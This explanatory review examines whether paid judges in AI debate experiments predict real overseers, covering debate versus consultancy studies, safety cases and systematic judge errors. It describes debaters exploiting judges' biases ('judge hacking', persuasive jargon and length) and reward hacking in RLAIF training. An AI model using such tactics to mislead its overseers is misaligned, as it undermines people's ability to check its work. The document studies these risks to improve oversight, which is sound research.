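# Do paid judges in AI debate experiments predict how real overseers behave?

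## Experimental judges and real overseers

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that following the argument will let people settle questions they could not settle alone, and so continue to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Whether people can do this depends partly on psychology, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that only experiments on people can resolve such uncertainties. Researchers have since run such experiments, mostly with judges paid by the hour or by the task. The people who supervise AI systems in practice have jobs, deadlines and something to lose, and it is an open question how well the experimental judges predict their behavior.

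*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reproduces several of its trials in full. In one, the judge is asked who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what part she plays in the first two chapters. The judge has not read the story and cannot open it. The screen shows two answers, both of which describe Teena as the friend and neighbour of a character called Eddie. In answer A she joins him on a hike to prospect for uranium, and in answer B he teaches her about isotopes on a hike.

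Two AI debaters, who can both read the whole story, argue one side each over three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. The interface highlights in green any quotation that matches the story word for word. In the first round, debater A quotes lines about a morning of hiking and searching, debater B quotes Eddie's long explanation of isotopes, and both answers look sound. Debater A then points out that Eddie gives his explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him for it. Debater B insists that the hike was a lesson too, and eventually claims that there are lessons throughout the story.

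The judge writes a few lines of reasoning, including that the talk about isotopes seems to belong to the dinner, and puts 85% on answer A. The form accepts confidence in steps of 5%, up to 95%, but excludes 50%, so the judge has to favor one answer. Answer A is correct, but the judge never finds out, because the platform reveals right answers only during training. The pay is $35 an hour whichever answer the judge picks, and nobody acts on the verdict about Teena. Khan and colleagues chose this trial as an example of a success, and the same appendix contains others in which the judge was wrong.

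### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, suggested using a human judge to train AI systems through a game. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, a developer can take an agent's answer without staging a debate. Because human time is expensive, a second model can also learn to predict the human verdicts and replace the judge in most games. The human verdict is therefore a training label, which bears on whose behaviour the experiments are supposed to predict.

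Experimenters usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions the consultant and decides whether to believe it. The consultant must defend a randomly chosen answer, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice as much space as a single debater, so each round contained as much argument as a round of debate.

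Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people score or rank highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns only to sound truthful. Consultancy makes that danger explicit, because the adviser is told to mislead the judge in half of the sessions. This also makes it an easy baseline for debate to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) prefers "open" consultancy, where the adviser picks the answer it will defend.

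Most human oversight today looks more like consultancy than like debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no second system arguing the other side. Unlike an experimental consultant, however, the deployed model isn't told to argue for a false answer half the time.

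In the Teena trial, the debaters had the story and the judge did not, because an experiment of this kind needs questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot. Comprehension questions about a story the judge hasn't seen meet that need. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, which confirmed that judges had little idea of the answer at the start. Khan and colleagues had first tried debates in which language models filled every role and all had the same information. On nine of ten test sets, these debates did worse than simply asking a model. The researchers concluded that a judge with its own knowledge of the subject can ignore the transcript, and that hiding the text forces the judge to depend on the debaters.

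However, a hidden text stands for only one kind of ignorance, which Michael and colleagues list among their limitations. A real overseer can often look at everything. For example, a programmer reviewing an AI system's code can open every file but lacks the time or skill to understand them all. Zhang and colleagues list effort, cognitive load, expertise and fatigue as limits on a person's checking, and hiding a story from the judge reproduces none of these very well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no private text. They created the gap between debater and judge by pairing a strong model with members of the public who had no expertise in the scientific topics under debate.

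### Who the overseers are

A judge is the person or model that gives the verdict in an experiment. An overseer is a person whose verdict on an AI system's output or action has real consequences. Overseers fall into roughly four groups, which differ in how closely their situations resemble the Teena trial.

Contractors label training data by comparing or scoring model outputs, and developers train models on the results. Many are crowdworkers, people whom a company recruits through an online platform and pays by the task or the hour, usually without knowing them. Khan and colleagues found their judges on such a platform. For this group, the experimental judge and the overseer may be the same person, and the objection that paid judges are "only doing it for the money" has little force because contractors also work for money. The Teena judge is also close to the judge whom Irving and colleagues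 had in mind. It is still uncertain whether contractors work the same way when there are many more cases and no researcher holds an answer key.

An AI agent is a system that can act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions, for instance by running commands on a computer. Many agents ask their users to approve actions, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as "blurring the line between user and overseer". Nobody selected or trained these users for good judgement, and nobody pays them specifically to approve actions. They asked for the task because they wanted it done.

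Professionals review AI output as part of their work, for example when a radiologist checks a scan on which software has marked a suspected tumour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of oversight personnel, experts in the field and people trained specifically to monitor AI systems, and describes both as working within an organisation with rules, procedures and assigned responsibilities. A radiologist can see the scan, knows the field and has colleagues to ask, whereas the Teena judge had none of these advantages. A software developer who uses a coding agent at work is both a user and a professional.

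Staff at the companies that build AI models read transcripts of a model's behavior, follow up warnings from automated monitors and advise on whether the model is fit for release. They know far more about AI systems than crowdworkers do, and the company whose model they are judging pays their salary.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight is disconnected from practice because empirical work consists largely of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. This criticism is serious when the overseers are professionals or users, but weaker when they are contractors, because contractors' daily work consists of artificial checking tasks.

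### Two meanings of "motivated"

People who doubt the experiments often say that real overseers are more motivated than paid judges. "Motivated" can mean two things, and they need to be considered separately.

In the everyday sense a motivated person is willing to make an effort. Experimenters can influence this. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of results, but ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score, which they calculated as

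score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 *t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm rewards honesty about one's own confidence. A judge who believes answer A at 85% and reports 85% can expect a score of about −0.61 before the charge for rounds; the same judge reporting 95% can expect −0.71, because the rare miss becomes so costly. The second term puts a price on the judge's time. Nothing in the formula favours A over B. If the experimenters swapped the two labels, the judge's incentives would stay exactly as they were.

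In the other sense, a motivated person has an interest in a particular verdict. Suppose a developer must approve an agent's code change on the afternoon of a release and thinks there is a 15% chance that it breaks something. Approving it lets the release go out, while rejecting it means a late evening and an awkward conversation with a manager whose employer wants to ship. If the change is faulty, that may emerge weeks later and become somebody else's problem. The developer may work very hard, but at finding reasons why the change is probably fine, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An overseer who is blamed for accidents but never for delays will instead lean towards rejection. The job itself can also create such an interest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* allows for an oversight task with safety as its primary goal and operational efficiency as a secondary one, and these goals can conflict.

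A bonus for correct answers affects how hard a judge tries, but it doesn't give the judge a reason to want answer A to be true. An experiment that varies only the bonus therefore doesn't reproduce the situation of a developer who wants a particular answer to be true, however large the bonus is.

### What differs between the laboratory and the job

Effort and interest depend on circumstances, and seven of these differ between paid judging and most oversight at work:

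- Selection is how people come to be judges or overseers, whether through a platform's vetting, a hiring process or simply installing a product.
- Training is what they practise beforehand, including whether anyone tells them when they are wrong.
- Pay is what they earn for judging, and whether the amount depends on their verdicts.
- Stakes are what a wrong verdict costs the person who gave it, or anyone else.
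- Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish.
- Workload is how many verdicts a person must give, how much time each one allows, and what other work competes for attention.
- Prevalence is the share of cases that are actually bad, often about half in experiments and very low in practice.

### Levels and comparisons

A debate experiment can measure how accurate judges are under one procedure and which of two procedures makes them more accurate. The economists Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that for most laboratory studies only the direction of an effect needs to hold outside the laboratory, because such studies look for general principles of behaviour. On that view, an experiment with paid judges could succeed if it correctly showed which procedure makes real overseers more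 accurate, even if its percentages did not predict how accurate they would be.

Suppose that judges in a laboratory are right 85% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy, while busy overseers are right 70% of the time with debate and 60% with consultancy. (These figures, and any that follow, are invented.) The overseers are less accurate than the laboratory judges, but they still do better with debate than with consultancy. An organisation that used the experiment to choose between the two procedures would therefore have chosen the better one. If it also used the 85% figure to predict its reviewers' error rate, it would have expected 15% of their verdicts to be wrong, when the actual rate is 30%.

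The ranking stays the same in that example because working conditions lower both procedures' scores by the same 15 points. In practice, the effects may not be equal. A hurried overseer who stopped reading the Teena debate after the opening round would have seen two plausible quotations and no mention of the dinner, so haste could remove most of the benefit of debate while harming consultancy less.

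The accuracy ranking of debate and consultancy can flip even if people's behavior doesn't change, because accuracy also depends on how many of the AI system's answers are bad. Suppose that with consultancy people accept 90% of sound answers and reject 60% of bad ones, and that with debate they judge 85% of both kinds correctly. Debate is then more accurate when half of the answers are bad (85% against 75%), but consultancy is more accurate when only one in ten is bad (87% against 85%).

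| Out of 1,000 answers (invented figures) | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 500 bad answers: right verdicts | 750 | 850 |
| Practice, 100 bad answers: right verdicts | 870 | 850 |
| Practice: bad answers caught, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Practice: sound answers rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 135 |

Measured by overall accuracy, debate does much better than the alternative in the laboratory but slightly worse in practice. In practice it still catches 25 more bad answers, but it also rejects 45 more good ones, so it is the better procedure when missing an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed tumour surely meets that threshold, but a missed typing error in an internal memo probably doesn't.

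## What the case for debate assumes about its judges

The case for debate still holds if judges are often wrong, as long as debaters cannot predict where they will be wrong. For paid judges to stand in for real overseers, it is therefore more important that the two groups make the same kinds of mistakes, and that these mistakes are shared to a similar degree within each group, than that the groups are equally accurate.

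### The judge's task

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. A confident judge isn't enough to end it, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports. By the end, the judge has to assess a claim about passport services and can ignore everything else about the two destinations.

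Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which the judge is a fast algorithm. With only one debater, this judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. She then divides that half in the same way, and after about seven divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, which exposes Alice's error, so she does better to give the true count from the start.

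The proof assumes that the judge gets the final check right. Suppose the judge believes 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can now claim 26 primes and count 91 among them. Bob correctly challenges the part of the range that contains 91 each time, until only 91 is in dispute, and the judge rules for Alice. She can win with this lie every time, even though the judge is right about the other 99 numbers.

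How to choose and prepare people for this task is still a research problem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several questions inspired by Irving and Askell's essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They include whether to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, whether raters do better after discussing a case, and whether extra time for reflection improves verdicts enough to make up for collecting fewer of them.

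### Where human error enters the safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger of sabotage, for example through false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, doing what would take one or two weeks of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer trains the agent through debate both before and during its use.

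The developer must defend four claims, and human error bears on each of them:

1. *Training has brought the agents close to the best possible play.* Human error doesn't make this claim false, but it can make it worth much less. The best play is whatever wins the judge's verdict, so well-trained agents are also the ones most likely to have found the judge's weaknesses.
2. *At that level of play, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.* This fails if judges reward wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume "good human input", meaning that people, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.
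3. *Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.* Judges have to go on giving good verdicts, now on whatever questions the agent's work produces.
4. *The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.* This depends on the developer correcting a bad habit before it has done much damage.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues use the product ρ*k*, where ρ limits the harm from any one decision and *k* is the delay before retraining. If a false result wastes at most one day of research, and the developer retrains the agent after every 50 results, a new bad habit should waste at most 50 days. But the mathematical guarantee behind this reasoning requires a perfect training objective. If every judge accepts the same kind of false result, retraining rewards it again and the losses continue.

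Buhl and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and by excluding value judgments. They do not think their sketch can support a strong safety argument yet. It also depends on solving technical problems unrelated to the judges.

### Random and systematic errors

Majority voting reduces random errors, which differ from judge to judge, but not systematic errors that all the judges share. Suppose three judges are each wrong in 12% of cases and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them are wrong in 3 × 0.12² × 0.88 = 3.8% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.12³ = 0.2%. The majority therefore errs in about 4.0% of cases, or 1.4% with five such judges. But if the judges are all wrong about the same cases, the majority errs in 12% of cases,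 however many vote.

Real groups probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that 6% of cases fool every judge and that the judges' other errors are independent. Each judge can still have an error rate of 12%, but a majority of three now errs about 7.1% of the time, and adding judges cannot bring the rate below 6%. If we know only that judges were right 88% of the time, we can't tell which of these possibilities is true. To find out, researchers have to give several judges the same cases and see whether they make the same mistakes. Pooling verdicts can help in practice, since voting gave the most accurate human verdicts in the experiments of Carro and colleagues.

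The distinction between random and systematic errors matters even more in training. Random errors slow learning, but debaters can't exploit them because they favor each side equally often. A systematic error favors a particular kind of argument, so training rewards debaters for using such arguments. Human judges seem to make systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length. Taken together, the devices moved paid judges towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The size of the effect may not be typical, because the researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, but trained debaters would also keep the devices that worked.

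*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally get from the ones trained debaters steer them towards. In its prime numbers example, the judge is wrong about 1% of the numbers up to 100 but about all of the numbers that Alice chooses to dispute. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to use. Researchers can't observe which questions trained debaters will put to the judge until they have trained them, so an experiment with untrained debaters could make the same judges look much more reliable than they would be in use.

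The post proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of questions. If ε is 1%, Bob could overrule the verdict on 91 and defeat Alice's false count. But a dishonest Bob could also overrule the verdict on 89, which is prime, and defeat a true count of 25. Alice could therefore establish only conclusions that hold even if a few verdicts are wrong. She could still show that there are between 20 and 30 primes, but not the exact number.

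In the discussion below the post, a reader asked how an experiment could establish ε, since nobody has an answer key for many of the questions that matter. The reply suggested comparing ordinary verdicts with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until it began to interfere with useful work and then lower it a little. Researchers could use paid judges to run the comparison with expert teams, though it would miss any mistakes that the experts share.

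### Juries with different blind spots

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. "Judge hacking" means winning by exploiting a judge's biases. In the primes example, suppose one juror believes that 91 is prime, another believes it of 87 and a third believes it of 57. Alice could exploit any of them as a single judge, but whichever number she picks, the other two jurors outvote the one who is wrong. If all three believe that 91 is prime, the jury is no better than one of its members.

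Voudouris, Witte and Akata also hold that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater can find, which is a stricter test than doing well on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't apply this test, because their debaters had to defend assigned statements and so couldn't search for claims that fool people.

A group of overseers may lack the diversity of a group of paid judges, even if the individuals are equally capable. Colleagues at one company have similar training, and they may all want the same product to be released. If that makes them lenient, they will be lenient about the same cases, and adding more colleagues to the panel won't correct the error. Judges recruited from a platform have no stake in the release, so they would not make this error, but they may share others, such as favoring long answers, that specialists might not make. The experiment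 could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the overseers would judge, and the judges' average score would not show which.

### Model judges and the role left for people

In recent work on debate as a training method, the judge is often another AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. In the baseline, the judge simply approved or rejected each solution. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct, a pattern called reward hacking. In the debate version, a critic argued that each solution was wrong and was rewarded more when the judge favored the solution less. The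 judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

However, debate did not remove the judge's biases. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, although this could also keep a critic from fully explaining a real mistake. They were already averaging eight votes from the judge on every solution. As with the three judges who share an error, averaging reduces random variation but cannot correct a preference present in all eight votes.

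Kenton and colleagues withheld the answer key to the mathematics problems from the debate training, then used it to measure the judge's failures. They want to use debate on tasks without an answer key, including open-ended research and summaries of long documents. On those tasks, someone would need another way to notice that the judge had started to reward bad work.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures only the quality of the judge's labels and trains no model on them. A critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to treat its objections as testimony. A tired or hurried person could easily do the same, so a human judge's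 willingness to check would also have to carry over from the experiment to the job.

In the original debate proposal, the model that replaces the human judge still learns from human verdicts, and Irving and colleagues suggest testing it by showing the same debate to the model and a person. Training on many verdicts should largely remove the effect of people's random errors, but the model would learn any bias those people share and apply it to every debate it judged.

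People also choose the training data and investigate suspicious behavior. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgment is critical at every stage of training and oversight, and that limited attention and expertise are among its main weaknesses. UK AISI expects that when an automated monitor raises an alarm, a person will eventually have to confirm any costly response. By default, nearly all the cases that person sees might be harmless, whereas the judge in the Teena trial saw two answers and knew that one was wrong.

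None of this work reports a developer using human-judged debate to supervise a deployed system. Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment, and Kenton and colleagues report a training experiment with a model as judge. The overseers whose behavior the debate experiments are meant to predict are therefore partly hypothetical, and nobody can yet compare paid judges with people who judge debates as part of their job. For now, paid judges can only be compared with contractors, users and professionals who do related work, usually without a debate to read.

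## How judges were recruited, paid and tested in debate experiments

The judges in debate experiments have ranged from university debaters to members of the public who read one debate each, and nobody acted on their verdicts. Three experiments have detailed descriptions of their judges. The results of all three favored debate, but the judges' accuracy with debate was 84%, 88% and 58%.

### From university debaters to platform workers

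The earliest experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, followed by *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People, not AI systems, wrote the arguments, and the questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts that later experimenters also used. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), this work tied pay to the quality of people's responses. Rewarding good work was therefore apparently not enough to make a short debate useful.

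Michael and colleagues then ran longer debates at New York University, between February and August 2023, with people who were good at arguing. The 19 participants, all university employees at the time, were twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Everyone both debated and judged, so judges had spent other sessions trying to mislead colleagues about the same kind of story, which few overseers have done. The platform showed the correct answer after every session, so judges could learn from their mistakes.

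Six of the judges were researchers, which is a weakness because they presumably hoped that debate would work. They didn't know which answer was right, so this hope could not bias them towards a particular answer, but it might have made them try harder in debates than in consultancies. Their flat hourly pay neither encouraged nor discouraged this.

With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers added consultancy only in June and the mix of participants changed over the months. They partially checked for this.

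When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was less successful at deceiving judges. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Debate's advantage therefore depended on who was arguing, even though the judges came from the same small group and worked for the same kind of pay. Even with perfectly representative judges, an experiment could rank debate and consultancy wrongly for a future system that is better at deception.

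Accuracy also varied widely between judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half of the group reached at least 90%. An organization that could identify such people would do much better than the 84% average.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues looked for judges on Pareto, a platform that recruits annotators through referrals. They took on 30 people, trained and tested them, and kept 21. They chose people whose verdicts agreed with those of other judges and who wrote good explanations, rather than the most accurate people, because they wanted a procedure that would work without an answer key. A company that supervises a system on questions its staff cannot answer would also have no answer key, so this part of the experiment is quite realistic.

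Selecting judges for agreement, however, could leave a panel whose members make the same mistakes. A judge who often disagrees with the others may be careless, or may be the only one who notices a misleading argument.

The 21 judges were also well practised. Before the main test, they spent five weeks on seven trial batches of questions while the researchers adjusted the models and instructions. The main test then gave each judge 47 questions over four weeks and produced 953 verdicts, about 45 per judge. Over the whole project, the researchers collected 6,476 verdicts and used more than a thousand hours of the annotators' time. If those hours cover all the verdicts, each took at least nine minutes on average, for a transcript of at most 900 words. Judges earned a flat $35 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

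In the main test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Some judges could question the AI debaters between rounds, while others read a finished transcript. Debate accuracy was the same either way, which surprised the researchers because questions should let a judge direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear.

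Debate therefore had the same ten-point advantage in this study as it had among the New York University judges with human debaters. But this doesn't show that platform workers and student debaters judge equally well, because Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Their first trial batch used a version of GPT-4 without any of their later improvements, which seems the closest match to the model used at New York University. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts was at least 86% in every batch that used GPT-4 models, compared with 78% at New York University. The Pareto workers might have been better judges, but the two teams also gave GPT-4 different instructions, and the Pareto workers always had three rounds to read, whereas the New York University judges could stop whenever they liked.

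The 21 judges' performance varied less in debate than in consultancy, where some were much easier to mislead than others. If that holds more widely, debate results should depend less on who the judge is than consultancy results do. But the researchers had already removed nine of the original 30 judges, so the comparison covers a narrower range of people than an ordinary workforce would.

Combining several judges' answers, with more weight given to confident answers, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Evidently, most mistakes were not shared by everyone who judged the question. Khan and colleagues leave open whether combining answers corrected for individual judges' errors or for debates in which the honest debater argued poorly. We would learn something about the judges only if the first explanation were correct.

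### How many mistakes could more effort have prevented?

People with real responsibility might try harder and do better than these figures suggest. Khan and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much extra effort could help. They read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for all 161 wrong verdicts in the main test, and labelled the causes. A verdict could have more than one cause. Judges had been wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

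Inattention, which meant misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence, was a factor in 25% of the debate errors and 11% of the consultancy errors. If perfect attention had corrected all of these errors, accuracy would have risen by 3 points in debate (a quarter of the 12% error rate), to 91%, and by 2.4 points in consultancy, to about 80%. These estimates are generous, since an inattentive judge may also have had a poor transcript.

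Michael and colleagues found inattention in 38% of debate errors and 20% of consultancy errors, though these percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts for each procedure. By the same calculation, perfect attention would have raised their judges' accuracy to at most about 90% in debate and 79% in consultancy. In both experiments, full attention would have raised accuracy somewhat and left the gap between the procedures almost unchanged.

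The most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' debates was that the debater defending the right answer chose poor quotations, which the judge couldn't control. This happened in 67% of the wrong verdicts, and often the debater never used a line from the story that would have settled the matter. In 26%, the same debater failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Some verdicts had more than one of these problems. Judges who could ask questions did no better than those who couldn't, even though a more conscientious judge could have asked for better evidence.

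Greater effort by judges might improve consultancy more than debate. In 14% of consultancy errors, the judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. If greater care had also prevented all of these, consultancy could have reached about 84% accuracy, and debate's lead would have shrunk from ten points to about seven. The biggest problem, present in 74% of consultancy errors, was that the judge never obtained the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Harder questioning sometimes works, but a judge who receives no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none. In some consultancies, an AI model had already asked the questions, so the human judge could only read the exchange.

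These estimates apply only to judges who try harder than those in the experiment, so they can't be used to tell how much accuracy would fall if judges tried less. The Pareto workers had passed a selection test and had plenty of time. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, none said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts in the New York University experiment, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. The leaderboard's small penalty for extra rounds may have encouraged this. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases or giving judges a stronger incentive to be right. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to avoid early stopping. An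 overseer with a deadline has a much stronger reason to stop early than these judges did, and may have no rule to prevent it.

### Members of the public with beliefs of their own

Overseers often have opinions about the matters they judge, whereas judges rarely have opinions about the plot of a science-fiction story they have never seen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by using claims about COVID-19 and climate change and dividing their judges into people with mainstream beliefs and people with sceptical ones. Debate helped the judges assess the claims, though Carro and colleagues say it helped less than in their own experiment the following year.

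Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion, on which people would have weaker beliefs. In one example, the participant first says whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chooses between two claims about the United States in the 1970s: that it banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debate for three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. One copy points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After the debate, the participant chooses again.

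The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and had to have English as their first language and a 95% approval rate for earlier work. About 690 took part, and the researchers kept 507 responses across five experimental conditions. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and randomly removed some others to balance the two belief groups. Such exclusions are normal in online research, but they make the sample more attentive than the people who signed up, whereas verdicts from people who rush still count at work.

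Each participant judged only one debate, so none could learn from practice. Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

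Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the individual results suggest. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size (*p* ≈ 0.25 on a standard test). The improvement from debate may also be smaller than 16 points. In two other conditions, participants read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussion afterwards made almost no difference. The average gain across the three debate groups was about ten points.

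Voting produced the best results. After the experiment, the researchers grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 45.8% and 65.3% when more confident people had more weight. But after the debate, majority votes were right on 83.3% of panels where most members had started with the true general belief and on only 41.7% where most had started with the false one. The debate and the vote often failed to correct a false belief that most of a panel shared, as one would expect of a systematic error.

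Even the best of these results is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Their judges had been selected and trained and had practised for weeks, all of which probably helped. Khan and colleagues' platform also checked quotations against the story, and they warned that without such a check a dishonest debater could make up an alternative account. In the supersonic aircraft debate, the researchers told participants not to consult any outside source, so they could not check the claims about Concorde. A real overseer could have looked them up in seconds. The laboratory figure might therefore be too low for overseers who can check facts and too high for those less attentive than the 507 participants.

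Pay varied between the conditions. It averaged £16.93 an hour for the basic debate, £11.48 for consultancy and between £10.40 and £19.63 for the others, plus bonuses in some cases. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay during the study as they learned how long the tasks took, and to get people to turn up on time for group discussions. The two lowest-paid conditions, consultancy and discussion with AI models, showed the smallest gains from reading the arguments. Pay probably doesn't explain this, since the best-paid condition improved less than the basic debate and hourly averages also depend on how fast people work. Still, the debate judges earned almost 50% more than the consultancy judges, and the design cannot separate the effect of the procedure from any effect of pay.

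These participants had beliefs but no stake in the outcome. Someone who doubted that supersonic aircraft existed could change sides without losing anything or being embarrassed. The experiments on beliefs show that debate can change some people's minds, but they don't test people who would lose something by changing theirs.

### Judges who defer to the system

A judge who always agrees with a consultant is right only half the time, so judges have good reason to be suspicious. Most people who use AI systems at work have less reason to be, because the system is usually right.

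Recchia and colleagues designed experiments closer to this situation. For the first, they recruited 192 people from Prolific with approval rates of at least 97%, and chose questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants discussed each question with the model. The other half first read arguments it had written for both answers, which resembles a debate without replies. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong.

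The method helped when the answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters, but this benefit was not visible in its average score. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong would give those cases twice as much weight as this one did, and far more than they would have in the daily work of someone overseeing a reliable system.

In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage either. Access to outside sources, which participants in the supersonic aircraft debate lacked, therefore doesn't guarantee that people will find errors.

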